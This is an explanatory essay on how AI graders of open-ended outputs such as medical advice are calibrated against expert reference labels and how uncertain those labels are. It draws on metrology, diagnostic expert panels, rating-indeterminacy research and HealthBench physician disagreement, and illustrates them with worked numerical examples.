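# What AI graders of open-ended outputs are calibrated against, and how uncertain that reference is

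## What calibration means and where the chain stops for AI graders

Developers and testers of language models now use other language models, called graders, "LLM judges" or "autograders", to score or accept outputs, usually against a written set of criteria called a rubric. Graders are most useful for open-ended outputs, such as essays, medical advice and research reports, which can be good in many different ways and so cannot be marked with a fixed answer key. Before relying on a grader, users normally compare its verdicts with those of human experts on a sample of outputs. The value of this comparison depends on how accurate the experts' verdicts are, and experts also make mistakes.

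Suppose a hospital is considering a chatbot for patients' questions. The vendor runs a grader over 1,000 of the chatbot's answers, and the grader accepts 800. The vendor reports that 80% of the answers are medically acceptable. A doctor on the hospital's board asks how anyone knows the 80% is right. The vendor replies that three physicians labelled 200 answers, and that the grader agreed with their majority verdict on 88% of them. The doctor can then ask how anyone knows the physicians' verdicts are right. The vendor will find this much harder to answer than a company that sells scales would find the equivalent question about its weights.

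### Standards, calibration and traceability

The terms used here come from the *International Vocabulary of Metrology*, the agreed dictionary of measurement science. A measurement standard is a reference with a stated value and a stated uncertainty, such as a steel weight certified as 1 kg, give or take 5 mg. Measurement uncertainty is a number that describes the spread of values one could reasonably assign to the thing measured, given what one knows. It differs from error, which is the distance from the true value. Nobody knows the error exactly, so metrologists publish an estimate of how large it might be.

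The vocabulary defines calibration as two steps, in a definition that *Glossary* (Theodorsson, 2022) reproduces for medical laboratories. The first is to compare the instrument's readings with the values of measurement standards, keeping track of the uncertainty in both. The second is to use that relation to turn later readings into results. A scale that reads 3% heavy across its whole range is usable once its owner knows to divide by 1.03. According to a note to the definition, people often mistake the first step for the whole of calibration. The chatbot vendor stopped after the first step, comparing the grader with the physicians but still reporting the grader's raw 80%.

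Traceability is a property of a result, such as the measured weight of a particular bag of flour. A result is traceable if a documented, unbroken chain of calibrations links it to a reference, with each calibration contributing to the uncertainty. *Metrological Traceability* (Possolo, Bruce and Watters) explains how the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) applies this definition, and two of its points also apply to AI graders. Whoever provides a result must describe the measurement process and the calibrations that link the result to the reference, so owning an instrument that NIST has calibrated is not enough to make results traceable. A traceable result can still be useless if its uncertainty is too large for the decision at hand.

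Every calibration chain ends in a primary standard, whose value is established without comparison to another standard for the same kind of quantity.

### From a shop scale to the kilogram

To calibrate a grocer's scale, a technician puts a 1 kg working weight on it and notes the reading. The technician trusts the working weight because a calibration laboratory compared it, on a much finer balance, with the laboratory's own reference weight. The laboratory trusts its reference weight because a national institute compared it with a national standard kilogram.

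Until 2019, national kilograms were periodically taken to Sèvres in France for comparison with the international prototype, a platinum–iridium cylinder. The prototype's mass was one kilogram by definition, so there was no better kilogram to compare it with. Since 2019, the kilogram has been defined by a fixed value of the Planck constant, a constant of quantum physics. A national institute can now establish a mass with a Kibble balance, which balances an object's weight against an electromagnetic force. The operators measure voltage, resistance, speed and local gravity, and need no reference weight. They work out the experiment's uncertainty from those measurements.

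Independent uncertainties combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so the total can only grow on the way down. The glossary's entry for a calibration hierarchy has it that uncertainty "necessarily increases" along the sequence. With invented but plausible round figures for a 1 kg load:

| Link | Uncertainty added at this link | Accumulated uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| National standard kilogram | 0.02 mg | 0.02 mg |
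| Laboratory's reference weight | 0.05 mg | 0.054 mg |
| Technician's working weight | 5 mg | just over 5 mg |
| Shop scale | 1,000 mg | just over 1,000 mg |

The grocer's customers can ignore everything above the last row. The scale's own uncertainty is 50,000 times that of the national kilogram, and even a serious error in the working weight would be negligible by comparison. People who say only that an instrument "has been calibrated" are usually relying, often without knowing it, on the reference being far less uncertain than the instrument.

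### The grader's chain

The grader corresponds to the shop scale. It is checked against the calibration set, which here is 200 answers, each with a reference label, the verdict that everyone treats as correct for the check. The labels come from the expert panel of three physicians, and the chain stops there because the panel has no higher reference to be checked against.

Adding a second panel of more senior physicians to check the first would still leave the chain ending in opinion, because the senior panel also reads the answers and judges them, and its judgements could be questioned in turn. The chain has no counterpart to the Kibble balance, no way to establish the correct verdict on an answer without relying on another judgement of the same kind. Some outputs, such as programs, can be at least partly checked this way, by running them to see whether they crash. For most medical advice,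 no such check is readily available.

A chemistry benchmark of October 2026 has the same structure. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, the company Scale AI and a centre at NIST built DualChem, a set of 600 questions on chemistry that could be used for good or harm. Experts curated the questions, and evaluators with doctorates reviewed them. Scale then ran about 30 models and found "significant" variation between the models and the experts in how serious they judged a question's dual-use potential to be. That gap reflects the models' error only to the extent that the experts' severity ratings are right, and a review by other experts is another judgement of the same kind.

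Two further differences from the grocer's chain make matters worse. The first is the size of the reference's error. If one in twenty of the physicians' majority verdicts were wrong, the reference's 5% error rate would be nearly half the grader's 12% rate of disagreement with the panel. In the grocer's chain, the kilogram's share was one part in 50,000. The 5% is made up, but experts disagree often enough that nobody should assume the real figure is negligible.

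The other difference is that NIST's reference materials come with a document that gives the value and its intended use and, for a certified value, also the uncertainty and a statement of traceability. Possolo and colleagues mention that NIST for decades used a separate name, "information values", for figures it published without a statement of uncertainty. A bare label of "acceptable" would have belonged in that category.

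The kilogram is arguably an unreasonable test, since acceptability is hardly a physical quantity. Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, lists reasons why AI is hard to measure in this way: the attributes of interest overlap or lack clear definitions, observers can only measure them indirectly, and systems change between measurements. He thinks measuring what AI systems do may be more like psychological testing than weighing. But he also complains that AI evaluation "has little in the way of metrology" and produces results that nobody can compare. His paper is a short proposal for a research programme and includes no measurements of how bad the problem is.

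The objection is right that medical advice has no primary standard like the Kibble balance, but the uncertainty and origin of a reference label can still be reported. Metrologists already deal with properties that have no magnitude, such as blood group, and Theodorsson notes that one may express the uncertainty of such a property as a probability. A reference label could therefore read "acceptable, probability 0.9". A panel could state that figure for medical advice, and a vendor could document who the physicians were and what they saw. The missing primary standard is a deeper problem. Some fields manage without one by agreeing on a reference. But the doctor on the board wanted to know whether the answers are safe to give to patients, and agreeing to treat three physicians as correct would answer a slightly different question.

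### The other meaning of "calibration"

Machine-learning researchers also use "calibration" to describe how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. A model is well calibrated in this sense if about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are correct.

A grader can have either property without the other. Some graders return only "accept" or "reject", with no confidence attached, but one can still calibrate them as a metrologist would, by measuring how often they accept good answers and how often they accept bad ones. Another grader may report 90% confidence and match the physicians' labels nine times in ten, so that its confidence fits the labels. The fit would be just as good if the physicians shared a mistake and the grader repeated it. The doctor's question about the 80% concerns calibration in the metrologist's sense.

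### Measures of accuracy and agreement

The vendor's 88% came from a table like this one:

| | Panel accepts | Panel rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader accepts | 152 | 16 | 168 |
| Grader rejects | 8 | 24 | 32 |
| Total | 160 | 40 | 200 |

The grader and the panel agree on 152 + 24 = 176 of 200 answers, or 88%, but this overall rate doesn't show how differently the grader performs on acceptable and unacceptable answers. Sensitivity is the share of truly acceptable outputs that a rater accepts, and specificity is the share of truly unacceptable outputs that it rejects. If we treat the panel's verdicts as the truth, the grader's sensitivity is 152/160, or 95%, but its specificity is only 24/40, or 60%. It accepts two in five of the answers that the physicians rejected, which are the ones a hospital worries about.

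With these two numbers the vendor can take the second step of calibration. If a share *p* of the 1,000 answers is acceptable, the grader should accept 95% of those and 40% of the others:

0.95*p* + 0.40(1 − *p*) = 0.80

This gives *p* = 0.40/0.55, or about 73%, compared with the reading of 80%. The estimate assumes that the physicians were right and that the grader behaves on the 1,000 answers as it did on the 200.

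Cohen's kappa measures how much two raters agree beyond what chance would produce. The grader accepts 84% of the 200 answers, the panel accepts 80%, and they agree on 88%. If each accepted answers at random at those rates, both would accept 67.2% of the time and both would reject 3.2% of the time, so they would agree 70.4% of the time. Kappa divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, which gives (0.88 − 0.704)/(1 − 0.704), or about 0.59. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. A grader that accepted every answer would agree with this panel 80% of the time but have a kappa of 0.

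Kappa also depends on the share of answers the panel accepts. If the same grader, with the same sensitivity and specificity, grades a set in which the panel accepts 95% of the answers, raw agreement rises to about 93% while kappa falls to about 0.44. This makes it risky to compare kappas from different calibration sets.

None of these measures can show that the panel is right. Kappa treats the two raters as equals, so it can't show which of them is mistaken when they differ. Sensitivity and specificity are defined for outputs that are *truly* acceptable or unacceptable, but the vendor can compute them only from the panel's labels. Accuracy in general has the same limitation. RAND found that in several cases a grader with a single rubric matched or exceeded the accuracy of nonexpert human graders, using less than a thousandth of the time and money. It measured accuracy by normalised mean absolute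 error, the average distance from a reference score put on a common scale. The result helps in choosing between graders and nonexperts because it ranks them by how close they come to the reference, but it doesn't measure how close the reference is to the truth.

Averaging more readings reduces random error but not systematic error. Random error varies from one reading to the next. If a scale's readings vary randomly by about 2 g, the random error in the average of 100 weighings is about 0.2 g. Systematic error shifts every reading in the same direction. If the grocer forgot to subtract the weight of a 50 g tray, the average of 100 weighings will still be about 50 g too high.

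The vendor's table contains both sorts of error. The 60% specificity was estimated from only 40 answers, so chance alone could easily have moved it by eight percentage points either way. That would have put the corrected 73% anywhere from about 68% to 76%. Labelling more answers would reduce this random error.

Suppose that a dosing guideline changed last year, that none of the three physicians noticed, and that 10 of the 160 answers they accepted follow the old one. The grader, trained on texts from before the change, accepts those 10 as well. Measured against the new guideline, its specificity is 24/50, or 48%, instead of 60%. Agreement with the panel is still 88% and kappa is still 0.59, because the table of grader and panel verdicts is unchanged. Collecting more answers would not reveal the problem, nor would adding physicians who also missed the change. This is a shared error, one that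 several raters make on the same outputs, and it is the main reason doubt about the reference labels (reference uncertainty) is harder to estimate than the vendor's arithmetic suggests.

### What official guidance asks for

Governments have begun to write guidance on how evaluators should check graders. NIST (2026) reported a "preliminary consensus" on automated evaluation from a December 2025 meeting in San Diego, where its AI centre hosted other governments' AI institutes, companies and technical organisations. On January 30, 2026, the centre released an initial public draft of its guidance, NIST AI 800-2, and asked for comments until March 31. NIST's announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, calls the practices preliminary and lists three parts: choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. The announcement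 does not discuss human labels, so it is unclear from it whether the draft covers how to validate them. Guidance that other governments helped to write in July 2026 still referred readers to the draft.

That guidance is *Best Practice*, by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The Network, formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, consists of the European Union and nine countries, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and Kenya. It wrote the document for third-party evaluators, who test models they did not build. The Network's central request on graders is that evaluators validate automated scoring "against human judgements on a representative sample". It calls this one of the most important procedural differences between human and automated grading, and repeats the request for language models that scan transcripts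 for cheating.

The Network also gives evaluators the option of using several graders or rubrics, computing the agreement between raters, and applying prediction-powered inference, which combines a small number of human labels with a large number of machine labels. These measures reduce some kinds of error, but standard prediction-powered inference assumes the human labels are correct, and agreement among graders cannot expose a mistake that they all make. The Network tells evaluators to check "the bias and calibration of the grader", but its glossary has no entry for calibration. Evaluators could therefore do quite different work depending on whether they read the word in its metrological or its machine-learning sense.

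The document gives no instructions on the human judgements themselves, including how many people should judge each output, what qualifications they need, how to settle their disagreements or what uncertainty to attach to the labels. It does call for "statistically robust" human baselines, but these are the scores people achieve when they take the same test, so this doesn't cover the people who mark it.

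Part of the gap follows from the document's scope. The Network wrote it for evaluators who use existing tests, did not cover building new ones, and refers readers elsewhere for detail on rubrics. An evaluator who adopts an existing benchmark may also inherit its labels and have little say in how they were made. But validating a grader on a fresh sample requires new human judgements, and the evaluator chooses who makes them. The request as written would be satisfied by one physician labelling a representative sample of 50 answers in an afternoon.

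## How expert judgements become reference labels

To produce its 200 reference labels, the hospital vendor chose the physicians, wrote their instructions, asked each for a verdict, combined the three verdicts and settled any splits. A different choice at any of these steps could change some labels from "acceptable" to "unacceptable", even if the chatbot's answers stayed the same.

Medical researchers have long used expert judgements as reference labels. When no single test can reliably establish whether a patient has a disease, they often ask several clinicians to study the patient's file and settle on a diagnosis, which then serves as the reference for judging a new test. *Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research* (Bertens, Broekhuizen and colleagues, 2013) reviewed 81 such studies, the latest from 2012, and found that 67 left out key information about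 how their panels had worked. The review predates AI graders but addresses the same problem of checking a new instrument against a panel because nothing better exists.

### Choosing the experts

A cardiologist may reject a chatbot's answer about chest pain because it omits a rare but dangerous cause, while a general practitioner may accept the same answer because it tells the patient to call an ambulance. A panel of three cardiologists could therefore label the answer differently from a panel of three general practitioners, even if everyone on both panels judged it carefully.

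Panels in diagnostic research are small. Of the 63 studies that reported panel size, 29 used two experts and 18 used three, and the largest panel had nine. Bertens and colleagues think this is low, given that researchers convene panels because the diagnosis is not straightforward. In 37 of 61 studies, the panel covered more than one field of expertise. Many authors called their panel members "experts" but said little or nothing about their profession, years of experience or familiarity with the disease. The vendor's label "three physicians" also gives little of this information.

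It also matters whether the same people label every answer. If one trio labels the answers on heart disease and a stricter trio labels those on diabetes, the chatbot will look worse at diabetes. The review recommends keeping the same members throughout or, if that is impractical, keeping one member or one specialty constant.

### Writing the instructions and choosing what to show

The workshop paper *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* describes two ways that instructions can fail to determine a label. A task is ambiguous if the rater lacks the context to know what the speaker meant, and vague if a central concept is poorly defined. A patient's question "Can I take ibuprofen with this?" is ambiguous if the physician can't see which medicine "this" is. "Acceptable" is vague because it could mean harmless or as good as a competent doctor's answer. An answer that is safe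 but omits useful advice is acceptable only in the first sense, so adding one sentence to the rubric could change its label.

The experts' verdicts also depend on the information available to them. Nearly all the diagnostic studies gave their panels written summaries, and only nine also included original test results, such as X-ray images. The vendor has to decide whether physicians see the whole conversation and whether they may look things up. Three physicians who missed last year's change in a dosing guideline might well have caught the outdated answers if the vendor had attached the current guideline.

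The physicians should probably not see the grader's verdict at first. Diagnostic researchers call it incorporation bias when the result of the test under study helps determine the reference diagnosis. The panel may give that result too much weight, which makes the test look more accurate than it is. Of the 32 studies that withheld some information from their panels, 23 withheld the result of the test under study. But withholding the result may also deprive the panel of information that would have corrected a mistake. A grader might likewise detect a drug interaction that all three physicians overlooked.

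Two of the studies handled this by having the panel diagnose each patient twice, before and after seeing the test result. A vendor could likewise have physicians assign labels before and after reading the grader's reasons, and report how many labels changed. It would still need to choose which set of labels to use, but readers could see how much the choice mattered.

### Asking for a verdict

Rating tasks usually make the expert choose a single option, even if she thinks two are defensible. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, call this forced choice. They compare it with asking raters to select every option they consider reasonable, which gives a "response set". With a response set, a physician could rate an answer about back pain that is safe but lacks detail as both "acceptable" and "unacceptable".

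Their model traces a forced-choice rating back to three sources. One is real differences of interpretation, meaning differences between the response sets that raters would consistently give if they read carefully. Another is error, as when an inattentive rater overlooks a reasonable option or ticks a wrong one. The last is the forced-choice effect, which arises because a rater who finds two options reasonable has to pick one and may lean in a particular direction. For any one output, the model combines them as

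*O* = *F* *E* *θ*

Here *θ* lists the share of raters who hold each careful response set. The matrix *E* gives the probability that error turns one response set into another, and the matrix *F* gives the probability that a rater with a given response set picks each option when allowed only one. *O* is the resulting share of raters who choose each option, which is all a forced-choice survey can measure.

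To see how this works, suppose that on a careful reading 30% of physicians would tick only "acceptable" for some answer, 20% only "unacceptable", and 50% both. Suppose also that one in ten of the 20% misses a mistake in the answer and ticks only "acceptable". The shares are now 32%, 18% and 50%. The vendor then forces a choice:

| How the undecided 50% choose | Accept | Reject | Majority label |
|---|---|---|---|
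| "Acceptable" 80% of the time | 32% + 40% = 72% | 28% | Acceptable |
| "Acceptable" 20% of the time | 32% + 10% = 42% | 58% | Unacceptable |

The label flips between the two rows even though the physicians hold the same views of the answer in both. In this invented case, error changed the acceptance rate by two percentage points, and which way the undecided physicians leaned changed it by thirty.

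The vendor could not discover this from the forced choices, because an acceptance rate of 72% could also arise if 72% of physicians were sure that the answer is acceptable and 28% were sure that it isn't. Guerdan and colleagues prove that, even if raters make no errors, one can recover *θ* from *O* only if the task is "fully specified", with a separate option for each possible response set. For the hospital's labels, a third option such as "either verdict is reasonable" would be enough if the physicians always used it when it applied.

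In this model, only lapses of attention count as errors, and the target is whatever raters would consistently endorse on a careful reading. Physicians who carefully apply last year's dosing guideline would make no error in this sense, and their verdict would be included in *θ* as an interpretation. The method can therefore give the vendor a better account of what physicians think, but it doesn't test whether they are right.

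### How forced choice can favour the wrong grader

Graders also have to accept or reject borderline answers, and they may lean differently from people. When an answer is borderline for both, physicians may tend to reject it and a grader may tend to accept it, and the vendor will count the disagreement as the grader's mistake. Another grader with worse judgement could score higher merely because it leans the same way as the physicians.

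Guerdan and colleagues first explored this with simulated raters and graders. When raters and graders leaned in opposite directions on a task that was not fully specified, agreement with the raters' most common choice was an unreliable guide to which grader would work best. Rater error affected the ranking of graders less, even when raters gave a mistaken response set 30% of the time. They think this is because the error affects every grader's comparison, which limits the damage to the ranking. Rater error did substantially distort estimates of how common a property was among the outputs. The doctor on the hospital's board wants that kind of estimate, so she can take little comfort from the result about rankings.

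In the simulations, going from one rating per item to three improved the choice of grader more than anything else the researchers varied. But adding an "either verdict is reasonable" option to the form costs much less than tripling the number of physicians, and a single rating on a fully specified task with that option did as well as three ratings on a task without it.

They then used real data from Civil Comments, a collection of online comments that people had rated for toxicity. They treated the comments as if a language model had written them and had five models grade them, including Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Mistral Small. The data did not separate "not toxic" from "hard to say", so the researchers could not tell how many raters who chose either answer would also have considered "toxic" reasonable. They represented this unknown share by a parameter, *β*, and tried several values. For each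 value, they measured how often a grader agreed with the human raters on whether to allow or suppress a comment. They counted the human decision as "suppress" if at least half the raters would consider "toxic" a reasonable answer.

| Assumed *β* | Grader chosen by the usual agreement rate | Its consistency with human decisions | Best available consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0.61 | 0.61 (Claude Sonnet 3.5) |
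| 0.2 | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0.68 | 0.68 (Claude Sonnet 3.5) |
| 0.3 | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0.55 | 0.84 (Mistral Small) |
| 0.4 | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0.42 | 1.00 (Mistral Small) |

The usual method chose Claude Sonnet 3.5 every time, because it relies on forced choices, which don't change with *β*. At *β* = 0.3, that grader's consistency was 0.55, about 34% below the best available grader's 0.84. This 34% loss is the headline figure in the paper's first version. At *β* = 0.2 or below, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was the best grader.

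So the 34% depends on a value, 0.3, that nobody had measured. The researchers defend it by noting that the two graders closest to the human ratings, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Mistral Small, had values of 0.32 and 0.44 when they did the task themselves. This makes 0.3 conceivable, but the other three graders had values of 0.11 or less, and the researchers are using graders' values to estimate one for people. I would be reluctant to rely heavily on this argument.

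*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, the version published at NeurIPS, reports a broader test, with 11 real rating tasks and nine commercial models. Graders selected by the usual validation performed up to 31% worse than those selected with response sets. This is the figure to cite, though it is still the worst case and we can infer little from it about the typical loss. The comparison also assumes that response sets are the right reference. That seems reasonable for medical advice, since a hospital would presumably want to know if half its physicians thought an answer could fairly be called unacceptable.

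### Combining the verdicts

Most validations of graders keep only the most common verdict on each output, so a label from a 2–1 vote looks the same as one from a 3–0 vote. Diagnostic panels often discarded similar information. Of the 58 studies that described their categories, 33 recorded only whether the disease was present or absent, and the others used up to six levels of certainty. Bertens and colleagues recommend recording levels of certainty so that researchers can test whether their findings hold when doubtful cases count for less.

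The voting rule also changes labels. Suppose that each physician is right 80% of the time, on acceptable and unacceptable answers alike, and that their errors are independent. Under majority vote, the panel is right if all three are right or if exactly two are:

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896

The majority is therefore right 89.6% of the time, considerably more often than one physician. If the hospital instead labels an answer "acceptable" only when all three physicians accept it, the panel will catch 99.2% of unacceptable answers but pass only 51.2% of acceptable ones. Neither rule is correct in general. The stricter one may suit advice on drug doses, where a missed error can be fatal. If a vendor switches rules between reports, however, its chatbot will seem to have changed even if it hasn't.

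This calculation depends heavily on the experts' errors being independent, which is unlikely among physicians who trained on the same textbooks. Suppose 10% of answers mislead every expert, perhaps because they follow the old guideline, and each expert is still right 80% of the time overall. Each expert must then be right on 0.8/0.9, or about 88.9%, of the remaining answers. If their errors on those answers are independent, a majority of three is right on 96.6% of them, which is 0.9 × 96.6%, or about 87%, of the whole set.

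| Experts on the panel | Majority right, independent errors | Majority right, 10% of answers mislead everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 86.9% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 89.0% |
| 9 | 98.0% | 89.9% |

With three experts, the two columns differ by less than three percentage points, but the gap widens with larger panels because shared error keeps the right-hand column from ever passing 90%. A vendor who hired nine physicians and assumed their errors were independent would put the labels' error rate at 2% when it was really about 10%.

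Unanimity is also less reassuring when experts share errors. With independent errors, three experts agree on 52% of answers, and 98.5% of those unanimous verdicts are right, compared with 80% of the split ones. In the shared-error case, only about 86% of the unanimous verdicts are right, compared with about 89% of the split ones, because every expert gets the misleading answers wrong in the same way. A vendor who kept only the unanimous labels would then have a slightly worse reference than if they had kept every label.

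These numbers are invented. Real answers presumably vary from misleading nobody to misleading nearly everyone, and real experts differ in skill. Statisticians can sometimes infer the experts' accuracy from their pattern of agreement, but only with assumptions about the errors experts share.

### Resolving splits

The main ways to resolve disagreements between experts are to count votes, have the panel discuss the case, or pass it to another expert, often a more senior one. Voting is rare in diagnostic research. Bertens and colleagues found that only 29 of the 81 studies described how they handled disagreements. Thirteen of these used discussion, ten called in an additional expert, and two took the majority view. The other 52 studies reported no procedure, and many mentioned only a "consensus diagnosis", which might mean that the panel discussed the case at length or just that there was a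 panel.

Voting takes little effort, and anyone can check the result. It also keeps each expert's opinion independent, so the arithmetic above applies. Its weakness is that two physicians who don't know about a new dosing guideline can outvote one who does.

Discussion can fix this, because the physician can mention the guideline and the others can look it up and change the label. But the others may also change their judgements because they defer to whoever is most senior or most confident. If two experts always follow the third, the panel's verdicts become unanimous, while its accuracy falls from 89.6% to the 80% of a single person. Bertens and colleagues note that members' influence on each other can help or harm, and they found too little evidence to say whether group decisions are better than individual ones. Researchers nonetheless chose group decisions in 51 studies and individual ones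 in 17.

Passing split verdicts to a senior expert keeps the first verdicts independent and costs less than a meeting. It improves on voting only if the senior expert is more accurate than the majority on the split cases. If three independent experts are each right 80% of the time, the majority is right on 80% of splits, so the senior expert has to be right on more than 80% of them. Experts are likely to split on harder answers, so the senior expert's general reputation may be a poor guide to their accuracy on these cases.

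An adjudicator who sees only split cases also can't correct a mistake that everyone made. In the shared-error example, even an infallible adjudicator would raise the panel's accuracy to just under 90%, compared with 99.2% if errors were independent. The same limit applies to discussion when the panel meets only about disputed cases. In 22 of the diagnostic studies, the full panel assessed only some of the patients, usually those who had been hard to diagnose individually. This saves time, but I think anyone who does it should also send the adjudicator a random sample of the unanimous cases. If the adjudicator overturns many of them, the panel has a problem that reviewing only the split cases would miss.

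Experts will not reach agreement on some cases, so a default rule must decide those labels. One cardiovascular study in the review counted the disease as absent whenever the panel could not agree. For medical advice, a hospital might prefer the opposite default and label an unresolved answer unacceptable. The review advises settling the procedure at the start of a study, which also prevents a vendor from choosing the default after seeing which one makes the grader look better.

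If the vendor records each physician's verdict before any discussion, along with the final label and the reason for any change, anyone can later recompute the labels under another rule. A file with only the final labels doesn't allow this, and it can't show whether the panel would reach the same verdicts again. Only 17 of the 81 diagnostic studies reported an agreement percentage or a kappa for their panels.

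### When the label is a score

Some experts give scores instead of verdicts, for instance marks out of 100 for a research report. Chemists have a well-developed way of stating how uncertain an agreed number is, which comes from proficiency testing. An organiser sends samples of the same material to many laboratories, which analyse it without knowing the right result, and then scores each laboratory on how close it came. Thompson, Ellison and Wood (2006), in *The International Harmonized Protocol for the proficiency testing of analytical chemistry laboratories*, define the score as

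*z* = (*x* − *x*ₐ)/*σ*ₚ

where *x* is the laboratory's result, *x*ₐ is the "assigned value" that serves as the reference, and *σ*ₚ is a tolerance. A *z* between −2 and 2 usually counts as satisfactory, and one beyond −3 or 3 calls for an investigation. The organiser sets the tolerance by the accuracy that users of the results need, and does not derive it from how much the laboratories happen to differ.

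The assigned value can come from a certified material or, where none exists, from a consensus. The protocol requires organisers to report its uncertainty either way. A usual estimate of the uncertainty of a consensus is

*u* = 1.25 × *s*/√*n*

where *n* is the number of results and *s* is their robust standard deviation, a measure of spread that a few extreme results can't greatly affect. The factor of 1.25 allows for the consensus being less precise than a plain average. For results that follow a normal distribution, it is roughly the ratio between the uncertainty of a median and that of a mean.

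Organisers commonly want the uncertainty of the reference, *u*, to be less than 0.3 times the tolerance. They can then usually ignore it, because combining it with the tolerance gives a value at most about 4% larger than the tolerance alone (√(1 + 0.3²) ≈ 1.04).

Suppose nine experts mark a research report and their marks have a robust standard deviation of 12 points. The uncertainty of their consensus is 1.25 × 12/√9, or 5 points. If the vendor wants to hold a grader to a tolerance of 10 points, the uncertainty should be below 3, which would take more than 25 experts. A grader that gives 58 when the nine experts' consensus is 70 has a *z* of −1.2, which is satisfactory. But if the consensus is off by 5 points, the *z* could as easily be −0.7 or −1.7, and if the consensus is 10 points too low, the *z* is −2.2, which is outside the satisfactory range.

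This approach can plausibly be applied to essays or medical advice. ISO 13528, *Statistical methods for use in proficiency testing by interlaboratory comparison* (2022), covers both measurements and qualitative observations. A note on its scope extends its methods to expert opinion if the experts report their judgements in a form that can be compared objectively with an independent reference value or a consensus. A mark out of 100 and a verdict of "unacceptable" both seem to qualify, but the formula for *u* suits only the mark. The formula also works properly only if a gap of 10 points means about the same to every expert, which a vendor should check before relying on it.

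The formula is also valid only if the experts marked independently. If they discussed the report first, their marks will be closer together and *u* will shrink, even if the marks are no more accurate. Like the majority vote, the formula does not account for shared error. Nine experts who all admire a report with a fabricated source may differ by only 3 points, which gives a *u* of 1.25 points around a mark that is far too high. Thompson and colleagues tell organisers to consider whether they need an independent assigned value to check for bias across the whole group of laboratories. They also warn that expert laboratories which use only a routine procedure will tend to do no better on average than most of the participants they are supposed to judge. The same may be true of senior physicians who skim a chatbot's answer between appointments.

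## How much experts disagree, and why

The vendor's three physicians probably split on a fair number of the 200 answers. HealthBench, a medical benchmark that OpenAI released in 2025, gives some idea of how many. It scores chatbots' answers to health questions against criteria that physicians wrote. To check the benchmark's grader, OpenAI also asked physicians to judge whether an answer met a given criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyses 60,896 of these judgements, which 186 physicians made on 29,511 cases. Each case pairs one answer with one criterion, which physicians marked "met" or "not met".

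Physicians split on 22.5% of the cases. They marked "met" 77% of the time, and two people marking "met" at random at that rate would split on only 35% of cases. Averaged over cases, a pair of physicians disagreed about 22% of the time, which gives a Cohen's kappa of roughly 0.38. Because 94.1% of the cases had exactly two graders, nearly every split was one against one, so a majority vote gives no reference label for about a fifth of the cases.

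### What the 81.8% contains

Borgohain and Mariathas wanted to know where the variation in these verdicts comes from. Counting "met" as 1 and "not met" as 0, they fitted the model

*y* = *μ* + *a* + *b* + *e*

where *y* is a verdict, *μ* the average, *a* the physician's general leniency, *b* how easy the criterion is to meet, and *e* whatever remains.

| Source | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Physician | 0.0043 | 2.4% |
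| Criterion | 0.0286 | 15.8% |
| Residual | 0.1477 | 81.8% |

The physician's share of the variance is small, and dropping the votes of seven outlying physicians lowered the split rate by only 0.06 percentage points. But a variance of 0.0043 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.066, so a physician one standard deviation more lenient than average marks "met" about 7 percentage points more often. That difference hardly matters when 186 physicians share the work, but it could matter a lot if different physicians label different topics.

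The residual is harder to interpret. Borgohain and Mariathas equate it with two kinds of noise that Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein describe in *Noise*. Pattern noise is a person's idiosyncratic reaction to particular cases, such as a physician who is unusually strict about headaches. Occasion noise is how much a person's verdict on the same case would vary from day to day. On this interpretation, expert noise makes up more than four fifths of the variation in the labels.

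The model doesn't support that interpretation, because it has no term for the case. Suppose the criterion is "tells the patient to call an ambulance", and one answer plainly does so while another plainly doesn't. Every physician marks the first "met" and the second "not met", so they agree completely. But the criterion and the physicians are the same for both answers, so neither *a* nor *b* can account for the difference between the marks, and it ends up in the residual.

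The rate of disagreement between pairs shows how large this effect is. When two verdicts on the same case differ, the square of their difference is 1, and otherwise it is 0. The variance within a case is half the average squared difference, so a disagreement rate of 0.22 implies a within-case variance of about 0.11. The residual is 0.148. Roughly a quarter of it therefore reflects real differences between answers and isn't disagreement. The share rises slightly, to 28%, after subtracting the physicians' general leniency from the 0.11, since the model already counts that separately:

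| Source | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians' general leniency | 0.004 | 2% |
| Criterion | 0.029 | 16% |
| Other differences between cases | 0.042 | 23% |
| Other disagreement within a case | 0.106 | 59% |

These figures are approximate because the 0.22 comes from a separate model. Disagreement within cases is still the largest part of the variation, which supports a weaker form of the paper's main conclusion, but about 60% is a better estimate of expert noise than 82%. Nearly every case has at least two verdicts, so adding a term for the case to the model would give a direct estimate.

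Even the 60% mixes pattern noise with occasion noise. No physician judged the same case twice, so we can't tell from the data how often physicians would disagree with themselves. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study of breast biopsies in which pathologists who saw the same slide again repeated a diagnosis of atypia, a borderline category, only 53% of the time. They suggest that occasion noise could account for 20–40% of the residual, but this is an extrapolation from pathology.

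### Which cases split physicians

A separate analysis of what predicts these splits found that most of the obvious candidates explained little. The criterion accounted for only 3.6–6.9% of the variance in disagreement. None of the 300 pairs of medical specialties differed reliably. A model given the full text of the question, answer and criterion in numerical form did no better than chance at identifying the cases physicians would split on. The analysis also found no sign that physicians disagreed less within their own specialty, but this test was weak because the researchers had to guess each physician's specialty from the cases they had graded.

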